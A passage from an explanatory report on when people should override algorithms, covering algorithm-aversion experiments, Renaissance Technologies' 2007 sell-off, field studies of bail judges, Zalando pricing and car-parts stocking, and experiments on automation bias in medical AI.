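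The other experiments varied the task, the payment or the human alternative.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Human alternative | Average error: model, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' percentile in class | Participant | 22.1, 26.6 |
| 2 | 206 | Same, but everyone saw both sets of predictions | Participant | 22.6, 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | US states' rank by airline passengers | Participant | 4.5, 8.9 |
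| 3b | 1,036 | Same as 3a | Participant | 4.3, 8.3 |
| 4 | 354 | Students' percentile in class | Someone from experiment 1 | 22.0, 26.6 |

In the airline task, participants practised on ten states and bet on a single prediction, which earned $1 if it was exact and 15 cents less for each rank of error. The researchers repeated it as experiment 3b because similar studies before 3a had given weaker results. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the 3b data, gives the choices in each group.

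| What participants saw first | Share who bet on the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own predictions | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's predictions | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model at work cut the share of people who bet on it from 57% to 43%, although betting on the model would have earned them an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for betting on themselves. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people less willing to rely on their own predictions.

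The same drop appeared in experiments 1, 3a and 4. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model make smaller errors on average than the human. These people still bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference in experiment 3a could have been due to chance.

### How far confidence fell

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares people who saw nothing with people who saw only the forecaster in question.

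| Experiment | Confidence in the model: saw nothing, saw the model | Confidence in the human: saw nothing, saw the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04, 2.49 | 2.70, 2.47 |
| 3a | 3.40, 3.34 | 2.85, 2.90 |
| 3b | 3.75, 3.34 | 2.92, 2.78 |
| 4 | 3.30, 2.86 | 3.11, 2.79 |

When Dietvorst and colleagues pooled the groups, seeing the model perform reduced participants' confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human perform reduced confidence in the human only in experiment 4. The human made larger errors, so the size of the mistakes alone does not explain the difference.

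Some loss of confidence was justified, however, because people had started with unrealistic expectations. In experiment 3b, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got about six right, and people got about two. Participants who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen their own results expected to get eight. These estimates were about half the earlier ones but still far too high.

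People's mistake was in how they acted on these beliefs. Participants in experiment 3b who had seen both sets of predictions guessed that the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average and that they missed by 8.3, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human. Participants answered these questions after betting, so some answers may have been rationalisations, but someone justifying a bet on themselves would be unlikely to describe the model as more accurate.

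The pay rule in experiment 1, which rewarded estimates within five percentiles of the truth, also made the model look bad. The model came that close only about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for the participants. Over 15 practice students, that is fewer than three hits for the model and about two for the participant. A participant who counted hits would have seen a model that was usually wrong and only slightly better than they were.

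### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Other researchers had predicted aversion when asked to guess the result. According to the abstract, which Collins reproduces in *Algorithm aversion*, the preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

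The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in experiment 3b who had not seen the model perform also tended to bet on it. In the experiments on business students, participants were more willing to back the model against a stranger than against themselves. Unlike Logg's lay participants, overseers see the model's errors, compare its decisions with their own and often have expertise, so algorithm appreciation is least likely to persist among them.

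Aversion also seems to be weaker when the algorithm's errors are small. The correlation between seeing both forecasters and betting against the model works out at 0.38 in experiment 1 and only 0.12 to 0.15 in the two airline experiments, where the model was typically off by no more than five ranks. The comparison is rough, since the airline participants were recruited online and bet on one prediction instead of ten. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would stay with a sufficiently accurate model, citing Nate Silver's election model, which was widely admired in 2012 after it called all 50 states correctly. But they doubt that the enthusiasm would extend to models with visible errors.

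More recent work does not support the idea that people generally dislike machines. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each one. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Berger and colleagues found people reluctant to take an AI's advice, but people may be just as reluctant to take a human's. Replacing the human overseer with an AI would not necessarily remove the problem. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that language models are also biased about whom to trust.

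The evidence for algorithm aversion is strongest for people who have seen a model err and can use their own judgement instead. Most overseers are in this position after a run of errors.

### Perfection, learning and blame

One common explanation is that people demand perfection from machines. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists this as a proposed cause, along with a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes. In one version of this explanation, people accept that the model is better on average but choose the human because they think the human is more likely to be exactly right. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this and found that every group thought the model was more likely to be exactly right. Even among people who expected the model to give more perfect answers than they would, seeing it perform reduced support for it from 63% to 55%.

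Another possible explanation is that people expect so much of a machine that any error disappoints them. The inflated expectations in experiment 3b fit this explanation. But in experiment 3a, people who had watched the model rated its performance at 2.99 on a scale from 1 (much worse than expected) to 5 (much better), which is almost exactly neutral.

People may instead believe that a person will learn from a mistake and a machine will repeat it. In four of the experiments, participants rated the human as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) examined this belief in seven preregistered studies. It is reasonable for a model with fixed coefficients, which will treat the next similar case in the same way, but people overestimate how much the human will improve. Participants in experiment 2 missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles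 over 15 students, with feedback after each, and by 28.6 over the next ten. They had improved very little with practice, and the model still beat them by six percentiles.

Fear of blame cannot explain the original results, because participants bet only their own bonus and answered to nobody. It may still matter at work, where a doctor or fund manager could be blamed for using an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. But fear of blame can also discourage overrides, as the EDPS observed. The effect depends on whether an organisation is quicker to punish people for trusting the model or for overruling it.

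Overconfidence has better experimental support than any of these. In experiment 2, some participants earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. The easier target raised their confidence in their own predictions from 2.67 to 3.20 but barely changed their confidence in the model, and they bet on the model less often. Before taking over, an overseer should therefore check how well people have done on the same cases, because the model's errors alone cannot show that a person would do better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) examines another remedy, which is to let people adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts slightly. This makes them more willing to use it.

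### Renaissance Technologies in August 2007

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies in 1982. Its main fund, Medallion, trades by computer model and has one of the best records in investing history.

The firm nearly abandoned its most valuable model early on. In 1995 its system for trading shares was losing money, and Simons gave the two scientists in charge, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, six months to make it work. In an interview with Barry Ritholtz (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman said that a junior colleague, David Magerman, then went through the code and found that an S&P 500 price that should have updated automatically was a fixed number. Once they corrected it, the system became enormously profitable. The losses were real evidence of a fault, but it was in one line of code rather than in the idea behind the model.

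The decision in August 2007 was harder because nobody could find a fault. Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) gives the fullest account. Medallion was up 50% for the year by July. Its share trading was market-neutral, balancing shares it had bought against shares it had sold short (borrowed and sold, to profit if they fell), so a general fall in the market should have done little harm. On Monday 6 August, Medallion and other funds that traded by computer model suddenly began to lose heavily, and the losses were worse on Tuesday.

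On Wednesday the executives met in a room where charts showed how much more Medallion could lose before its banks demanded extra collateral. One group of shares had already fallen far enough to trigger such a demand. Brown argued that the sell-off would be short and that the firm should keep to its system, which was already buying more. Mercer seemed to agree, and Henry Laufer, another senior scientist, wanted to let the models run. Simons overruled them. "Our job is to survive," he said, adding that they could buy again later if they were wrong.

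Medallion started selling on Thursday. The first sales pushed prices down further and added to its losses, which by then exceeded $1 billion for the week, or about 20% of the fund. A second fund, which Renaissance ran for outside investors, was down nearly $3 billion, or about 10%. Some of the firm's scientists were furious, more about the interference than the losses. Medallion sold again on Friday morning, but the market absorbed the sales, and Simons stopped the selling. By Monday both funds were making money. When an employee complained that the firm had given up a lot of profit, Simons replied that he would make the same decision again.

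### Whether Renaissance sold at all

Bloomberg had published a different version three years earlier. In *Inside a Moneymaking Machine Like No Other* (2016), Katherine Burton reported that Medallion lost almost $1 billion, around a fifth of the fund, and that its executives prepared to sell but were only "on the verge of capitulating" when the market rebounded. Medallion finished the year up 85.9%. According to Burton, the executives learned not to mess with the models.

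Zuckerman and Burton agree on the size of the loss and on the recovery, but disagree about whether Simons overrode the system. Zuckerman's account of this is more credible. It describes two days of sales, the market's response to each and the order to stop, and Simons's later defence makes little sense if he had sold nothing. Zuckerman also spent more than ten hours with Simons and interviewed over 40 current and former employees. Burton drew on more than two dozen interviews, but the firm's owners and executives declined to comment. Zuckerman's sources were recalling events from more than a decade earlier, so the exact words reported from the meeting are less reliable than the fact of the sales.

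The difference between Burton's and Zuckerman's accounts matters because the case is now told as a lesson in leaving models alone. In Burton's account, the executives kept their positions through luck and came through because of the models. In Zuckerman's, the executives cut their positions and missed some of the rebound, but still had an excellent year. How much the sales cost them is unknown.

### Why so many models failed together

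Zuckerman reports that, as academics and others later explained it, at least one fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps because its investors needed cash to cover mortgage losses, and others rushed to reduce their borrowing. Renaissance shared about a quarter of its positions with rivals. When a rival closed its positions, it sold shares that Renaissance also owned and bought back shares that Renaissance had also sold short. Both moves hurt Renaissance, so being market-neutral did not protect it.

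Borrowing then spread the losses. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its own money and positions worth $5 billion. If the positions lose 4%, or $200 million, the fund has lost 20% of its capital. It now has $4.8 billion of positions on $800 million of capital, a ratio of six to one. To get back to five to one, it must sell another $800 million. Those sales lower the value of every other fund with the same positions, and some of those funds have to sell too.

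All of this could happen even if the models' forecasts were right. If a share falls only because a fund is desperate to sell it, it becomes a better bargain, and a system that buys bargains will buy more. Brown was right about that. But Simons told colleagues that the losses were more than 20 standard deviations from the average. If daily results followed the usual bell curve, a loss of that size would almost certainly not occur once in the age of the universe. The losses were therefore overwhelming evidence that the firm had misjudged its risks, whether or not its forecasts were right. It had not allowed for rivals who held the same shares and might all sell at once, and nobody in the room knew how much those rivals had left to sell.

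### Cutting risk to survive

The CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020) of Zuckerman's book says that Simons once overrode his system with "panicked sales" and calls this algorithm aversion. If the review means August 2007, the label doesn't fit well. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model and replaced it with worse forecasts, but Simons, Zuckerman told Ritholtz, thought the models would probably make money if the firm stuck with them. He worried that the firm might not survive until they did. Late 2018 is a better candidate for aversion. The stock market fell by about 20%, and Simons, who had a fortune of about $23 billion, called his wealth manager to ask whether to buy protection.

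The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* endorses Burton's moral for most investors but makes an exception for funds that borrow. An investor without debts can wait out a drawdown of any normal length, but nervous banks can seize a borrowing fund's positions and sell them at the worst moment. Simons also feared that if the banks lost heavily in the process, nobody would deal with the firm again.

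In the intervention threshold, p has to be the probability that losses will continue until the lenders take over, which could happen even to a sound model. Suppose that selling would forgo $400 million in profits if the market rebounded, and that holding would lose the fund's remaining $4 billion if it did not. Selling is then worthwhile if p exceeds 0.4/(0.4 + 4), or about 9%. If selling would save the fund in only half the cases where it would otherwise fail, the threshold rises to 17%. These figures are invented, but they show that someone could be more than 80% confident of a rebound, as Brown may have been, and still have good reason to sell.

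The rebound alone does not prove that Simons was wrong to sell, and some other funds recovered less well. Bloomberg reported in November 2007 that a large Goldman Sachs fund, Global Alpha, had fallen by more than 25% in the first three quarters of the year, while Medallion had gained more than 50%.

The risk of ruin is a reason to reduce a position, but not to distrust the model's forecasts or replace them with a person's. Simons sold in stages, watched how the market reacted to each sale, and stopped when the market no longer weakened. An overseer who has no lenders to satisfy, and whose losses are within the range a sound model would produce, cannot justify stepping in on the same grounds.

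## Whether overrides improve results

After an override, people usually can't tell what the model's decision would have achieved, as with Renaissance's sales in August 2007. But researchers have found ways to estimate this for decisions that recur thousands of times. In their field studies, the average effect of allowing overrides ranges from a clear loss to a clear gain, and the effect also varies widely between people and kinds of case.

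### Estimating the result of the decision not taken

Bail decisions show why it is hard to tell whether overrides improve results. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with a computed risk score available. The court learns whether a released defendant returns for trial and avoids another arrest, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, call this the selective label problem.

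Suppose an algorithm would release 1,000 defendants, 140 of whom would miss court or be arrested again. A judge overrides it and detains 100 of the 1,000, including 40 of the 140. Of the 900 released, 100 miss court or are arrested again, a rate of 11.1%. An analyst who assessed the algorithm on only those 900 would put its misconduct rate at 11.1% instead of 14%, wrongly crediting the algorithm with a reduction that came from the judge's overrides.

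Assumptions are a poor substitute for the missing outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests two opposite assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved well and that every one would have misbehaved. The share of judges in its data who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

Any better method starts with a log of what the model would have decided in every case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a tool can run silently, recording its recommendations even when nobody sees them. The log shows which decisions were overrides, but not what would have happened if people had followed the rejected recommendations.

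The most direct way to test whether overrides improve results is to block a random share of them. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers want to reverse 1,000 of a model's decisions. A computer picks 500 at random and lets the model's decision stand. If audits later find that the final decision was wrong in 20% of the cases where the override went through and 30% of the cases where it was blocked, overriding prevented ten mistakes per hundred cases, give or take about five. The handlers shouldn't know in advance which overrides will be blocked, or they may propose different ones. The insurer also has to accept acting on 500 decisions its own staff think are wrong.

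Researchers can compare decision-makers who receive similar cases when a randomized experiment would be hard to justify, such as one that jails people against a judge's wishes. If a rota assigns defendants to judges, differences in results between judges come from the judges and from chance. The method fails when difficult cases go to particular people, as when a hospital sends its riskiest patients to its best surgeon.

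A more common kind of experiment varies whether people see the recommendation at all. This measures the value of the advice, which may be zero even if some overrides are very good and others very bad. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first such field trial in a court, with 1,891 cases. When the tool displayed a recommendation, the court followed it 70% of the time, but its rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not change significantly.

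People may also treat a tool differently as they use it more, because they come to trust it or learn to ignore its alerts. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with this. They recommend giving some people the tool throughout a trial, never giving it to others, and starting or withdrawing it at different dates for the rest. Withdrawing the tool would show whether using it had weakened people's own judgement.

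### Bail judges in an American city

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judge received a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. Judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode it in 18% of cases.

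A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because they release fewer people. To remove this effect, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm).

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. M(algorithm) is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive ΔM means the judge's overrides made the results worse.

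To estimate M(algorithm), the researchers needed to know how detained people would have behaved if released. They relied on the judges' round-the-clock shifts, which made the choice of judge close to random among defendants arrested at about the same time. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. For each score, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing.

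On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. Luck does not explain all of the differences between judges, because their performance on the earlier half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance on the later half, after adjusting for statistical noise.

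Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. The researchers conclude that the city could have released everyone and had a lower misconduct rate, but that rate counts only people who were released. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with nearly 15 if all had been released. Detention therefore prevented some misconduct, even though the judges chose badly whom to detain.

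The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that they may care about things the algorithm ignores. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. The estimate relies on extending a line beyond most of the data. In a more cautious version, the researchers went only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and then assumed the best or worst about everyone else. They still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

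The result may not carry over to other tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk score. The tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than human decisions made without it, and it recommended cash bail too often. Overriding a tool like that could easily improve results.

### What set the better judges apart

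The better judges overrode about as often as the others, at the same risk scores and for defendants with similar records. In signal detection terms, the two groups were about equally ready to intervene but differed in discrimination, meaning how well they chose which cases to override. Only a past career in law enforcement predicted who did well, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict it.

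Angelova and colleagues trace the difference to private information, meaning facts that a judge has and the algorithm does not. The reports contained several such facts, including a missing telephone number or a pretrial officer's note that the defendant threatened someone's safety. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more willing to release people with warning notes or charges of violence against an adult, both of which did predict misconduct.

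A further test supports this explanation. For each group, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges did better than their model, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have improved by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring everything else about the case.

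The weaker judges also reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant before them. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial on earlier charges. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct among those released, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

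The two groups also set different conditions for release. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money, while the better ones more often required supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage came from these conditions rather than from better decisions about whom to release.

The evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Estimates for individual judges were so noisy that the researchers put a judge in the better group unless the probability of underperforming the algorithm was at least 90%, so that group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. Only 28 judges answered a survey about what they considered, although their answers fit the court data. The better judges reported paying less attention to race and more to mental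 health, addiction and the defendant's finances.

### Blocking price changes at Zalando

At Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, an algorithm sets most prices. It forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts and looks for the most profitable one, within limits on how fast and how far a price may fall. Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, can then set a lower price. They know about trends that the sales data do not yet show, but their discounts are the same in every country, whatever the local demand.

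*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested these overrides. Managers kept proposing discounts, but the company blocked them for a randomly chosen part of its product range. The researchers randomised groups of similar products instead of single items, because a discount on one pair of boots may draw customers away from a similar pair at full price, which would distort a comparison between the two.

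The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit commercial risk, it included only the half of overrides that looked worst in advance, based on the difference between the profit margins the company predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. The second covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group.

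| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: overrides predicted to be poor | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: products with an override | +14% | −39% | −38% | No significant change |
| Second experiment: whole range | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | No significant change | No significant change |

The 237% rise in profit looks large partly because the baseline was small. With the managers' discounts, one half of the products in the first experiment would have made a loss, offsetting part of the other half's profit. The experiment also lasted only 15 days, which was too short to show what happened to the clothes that the discounts would have sold. If Zalando later had to clear them at even lower prices, some of the gain would disappear.

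In the second experiment, the average masked differing effects. When Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by the same advance ranking, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though that result could be due to chance. The company could therefore tell the more useful overrides from the less useful ones before knowing how any of them would turn out.

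The researchers attribute the poor overrides mainly to the uniform discounts. Once the company blocked these, prices varied more from country to country. The researchers think the good overrides worked partly because managers could exceed the limits on the algorithm's price changes. Those limits protect Zalando from a bad forecast, but they also keep the algorithm from discounting steeply enough when a product needs it. A manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion can confidently set the steeper discount.

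The last row of the table shows why an experimenter needs to look beyond the overridden products. These products bring in about 15% of Zalando's revenue, so a 38% fall on them alone would cut the total by nearly 6%, but no such fall appeared across the whole range. The algorithm works towards a revenue target, and Huelden and colleagues believe that it offset the higher prices by lowering others.

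### Two experiments on car parts

A car parts shop has to guess which of tens of thousands of slow-selling items to keep in stock, because a customer whose car won't start will not wait for a delivery. One American retailer built a tool that marked poorly selling parts for removal from particular stores. The company's buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the tool's suggestions.

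Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, compared stores where the buyers' overrides took effect with stores where the company ignored them. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company chose the second group at random, and the trial covered more than 30,000 products over 12 months. Overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for parts new to the market. The loss came from established and declining parts, which made up the vast majority.

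New parts have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but the buyers could also get information from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through the dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore know which parts are failing before independent shops see any demand, and the researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers discuss such things all the time. For an old part, the sales history already contains most of what a supplier could add.

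A later experiment at an American car-parts chain had the opposite average result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found that human adjustments raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. The buyers changed the demand forecast, and the algorithm then set stock levels. That may be a better division of labour, because a buyer who has heard that a part is failing knows something about demand but not necessarily how many each store should hold. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not explain the different results.

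Adjusting a forecast has a cost even when the person knows something useful. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the buyer's adjustment. The new error is ε + η, and its variance is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η).

The middle term is noise that the buyer adds. The adjustment reduces the variance only if Cov(ε, η) is below −½ Var(η), so buyers must tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high, strongly enough to outweigh the noise.

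Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for a part that will sell 140. A well-informed buyer adds 30, which cuts the error from 40 to 10 and the squared error from 1,600 to 100. On another part the forecast is exactly right, but the buyer adds 30 on a hunch, creating a squared error of 900. The two adjustments together still help, because they reduce the total squared error from 1,600 to 1,000. If the buyer made the same mistake on a third part, the total would be 1,900, which is worse than if the buyer had left all three forecasts alone, despite having real information about one of them.

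Kesavan and colleagues report that buyers' adjustments in the experiment added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, so the buyers' information outweighed the noise they introduced. About two thirds of the gain in profit came from the tenth of products with the highest gross margins, while adjustments lost money on some of the low-margin products.

The buyers changed the forecast for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low. Limiting their changes to the 30% of products where they clearly helped would have increased the total gain by only about 7%, so the main reason to leave the rest alone would be to save the buyers' time.

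For products from large suppliers, buyers' adjustments raised profit, although the improvement in forecast accuracy was too small to be statistically significant. A retailer that judged its buyers on accuracy alone would have undervalued them.

### Whether people notice wrong advice

These averages do not show whether people can recognise a particular recommendation as wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test this. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records on the family. They need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases it rates most dangerous.

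For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zero, much like the blank repair estimates in the insurer's case, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that staff used their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring cases for investigation.

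Most of the errors were small, and the corrected score was only an estimate of risk, so a decision that matched it more closely was not necessarily better for the child. But the staff could hear the call and look up a family's records, so they could tell if the tool had wrongly treated the family as having no history with the county.

People with less information did worse in an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024). The researchers asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants chose between advice from a statistical model and advice from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. One group had to submit the advice unchanged, and the other could adjust it first.

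Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. Being able to change it also made them feel more confident in their predictions. Overall, their changes made the predictions less accurate than the model's advice alone, although the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They were less likely to correct the model's large errors than its small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to adjust the prediction by less.

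This may reflect a lack of information rather than carelessness. The participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil as the model did. The model's worst errors would be about pupils whose results were nothing like their profiles suggested, such as one with every advantage who did badly, and nothing in the profile could have warned the participants. The county's staff could check the score against a second source, which the students in Zurich didn't have.

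People may not use a second source even when they have one. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations in which participants judged defendants in a series of criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. The system's mistakes affected their verdicts.

### When overrides help

The best-supported condition for a useful override is that the person has information the algorithm lacks, as the buyers did about new car parts and the county's staff did about families. But people who have such information often misjudge when it matters. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of recent studies, describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people combined the algorithm's forecast with their own in the same proportions every time. Someone who does this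 will change the forecast too little when they know something important and too much when they don't.

Telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced this mistake. In the first car-parts experiment, for example, the tool already accounted for local car registrations and the weather. A buyer who knew that would have no reason to keep a part because of a cold winter, but might still keep it because a manufacturer had reported a wave of failures.

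The evidence on feedback is less consistent. Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges would benefit from regular reports on released defendants who went on to misbehave, but did not test this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay people predicted reoffending considerably better in an experiment that showed them each result immediately than in studies that did not. But participants in one of Dietvorst's experiments hardly improved despite getting feedback on 15 students in a row. Feedback may at least teach people their limits. In a hiring study by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), the share of managers who delegated to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they learned how good their own choices had been.

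Ordinary feedback is also one-sided. Judges hear about released defendants who commit violent crimes, but never about detained defendants who would have caused no trouble. A judge who learns only from mistaken releases will become harsher without getting better at identifying who is dangerous. Reports based on randomly blocked overrides, or on comparisons with colleagues, avoid this problem.

Overriding selectively helps when people choose the right cases, but overriding less often may not help by itself. The better and worse bail judges overrode at the same rate. By contrast, Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. A high override rate is a reason to look at someone's overrides, but only the results can show whether those overrides were bad.

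*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications in which people and an algorithm together did better than either alone in all four arrangements tested. The gain was larger when reviewers overruled the algorithm because of inconsistencies in its output. Such an inconsistency is evidence about the case at hand, unlike a general feeling that the algorithm has been doing badly.

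Most of this evidence concerns single decisions. An experimenter can block half of 1,000 price changes and compare the results, but a fund that switches off its only model gets one outcome and no comparison. Judging a whole model also takes different knowledge. A buyer may know that one part is about to sell well without knowing whether the forecasting model as a whole has stopped working. In Allegheny County, staff departed from wrong scores one case at a time, but the faulty queries kept producing more, and stopping them required somebody to find and fix the fault.

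## Why people fail to step in

The faulty queries in Allegheny County kept producing wrong scores until somebody found them. Overseers leave faults running for four main reasons. They may not notice the fault, may see a wrong output but defer to the machine, may be committed to the model or procedure, or may expect more blame for departing from it than for following it. Each reason needs its own remedy. For example, a clearer warning can help an overseer notice a fault, but it doesn't address their fear of being blamed for stepping in.

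### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI system breaks down (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The trial's 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

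In fact, the researchers had edited the advice so that it got worse with every ten recordings. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another clue that something was wrong.

| Recordings | AI correct | Participants correct after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | More than 60%, but less than unaided |
| 21–30 | 50% | More than 50%, but less than unaided |
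| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

Participants did worse than the AI while it worked well, and worse than they would have done alone once it began to fail. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so.

Every participant heard the recordings in the same order of decline, so fatigue could explain some of the fall. But half of them also answered before seeing each piece of advice, and the accuracy of those answers held steady. The final stage is harder to interpret because it combined useless advice with mismatched pictures.

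An earlier experiment shows automation bias in radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
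|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the image each time, so they had the evidence they needed to reject a bad suggestion. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, experience more than doubled accuracy, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference.

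### Why judging first did not help

A common remedy for automation bias is to make people give their own answer before they see the machine's. Half of the participants in the heart-sound trial did this and could then revise their answer. They did no better overall than those who saw the advice first, and on the last ten recordings they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the other group.

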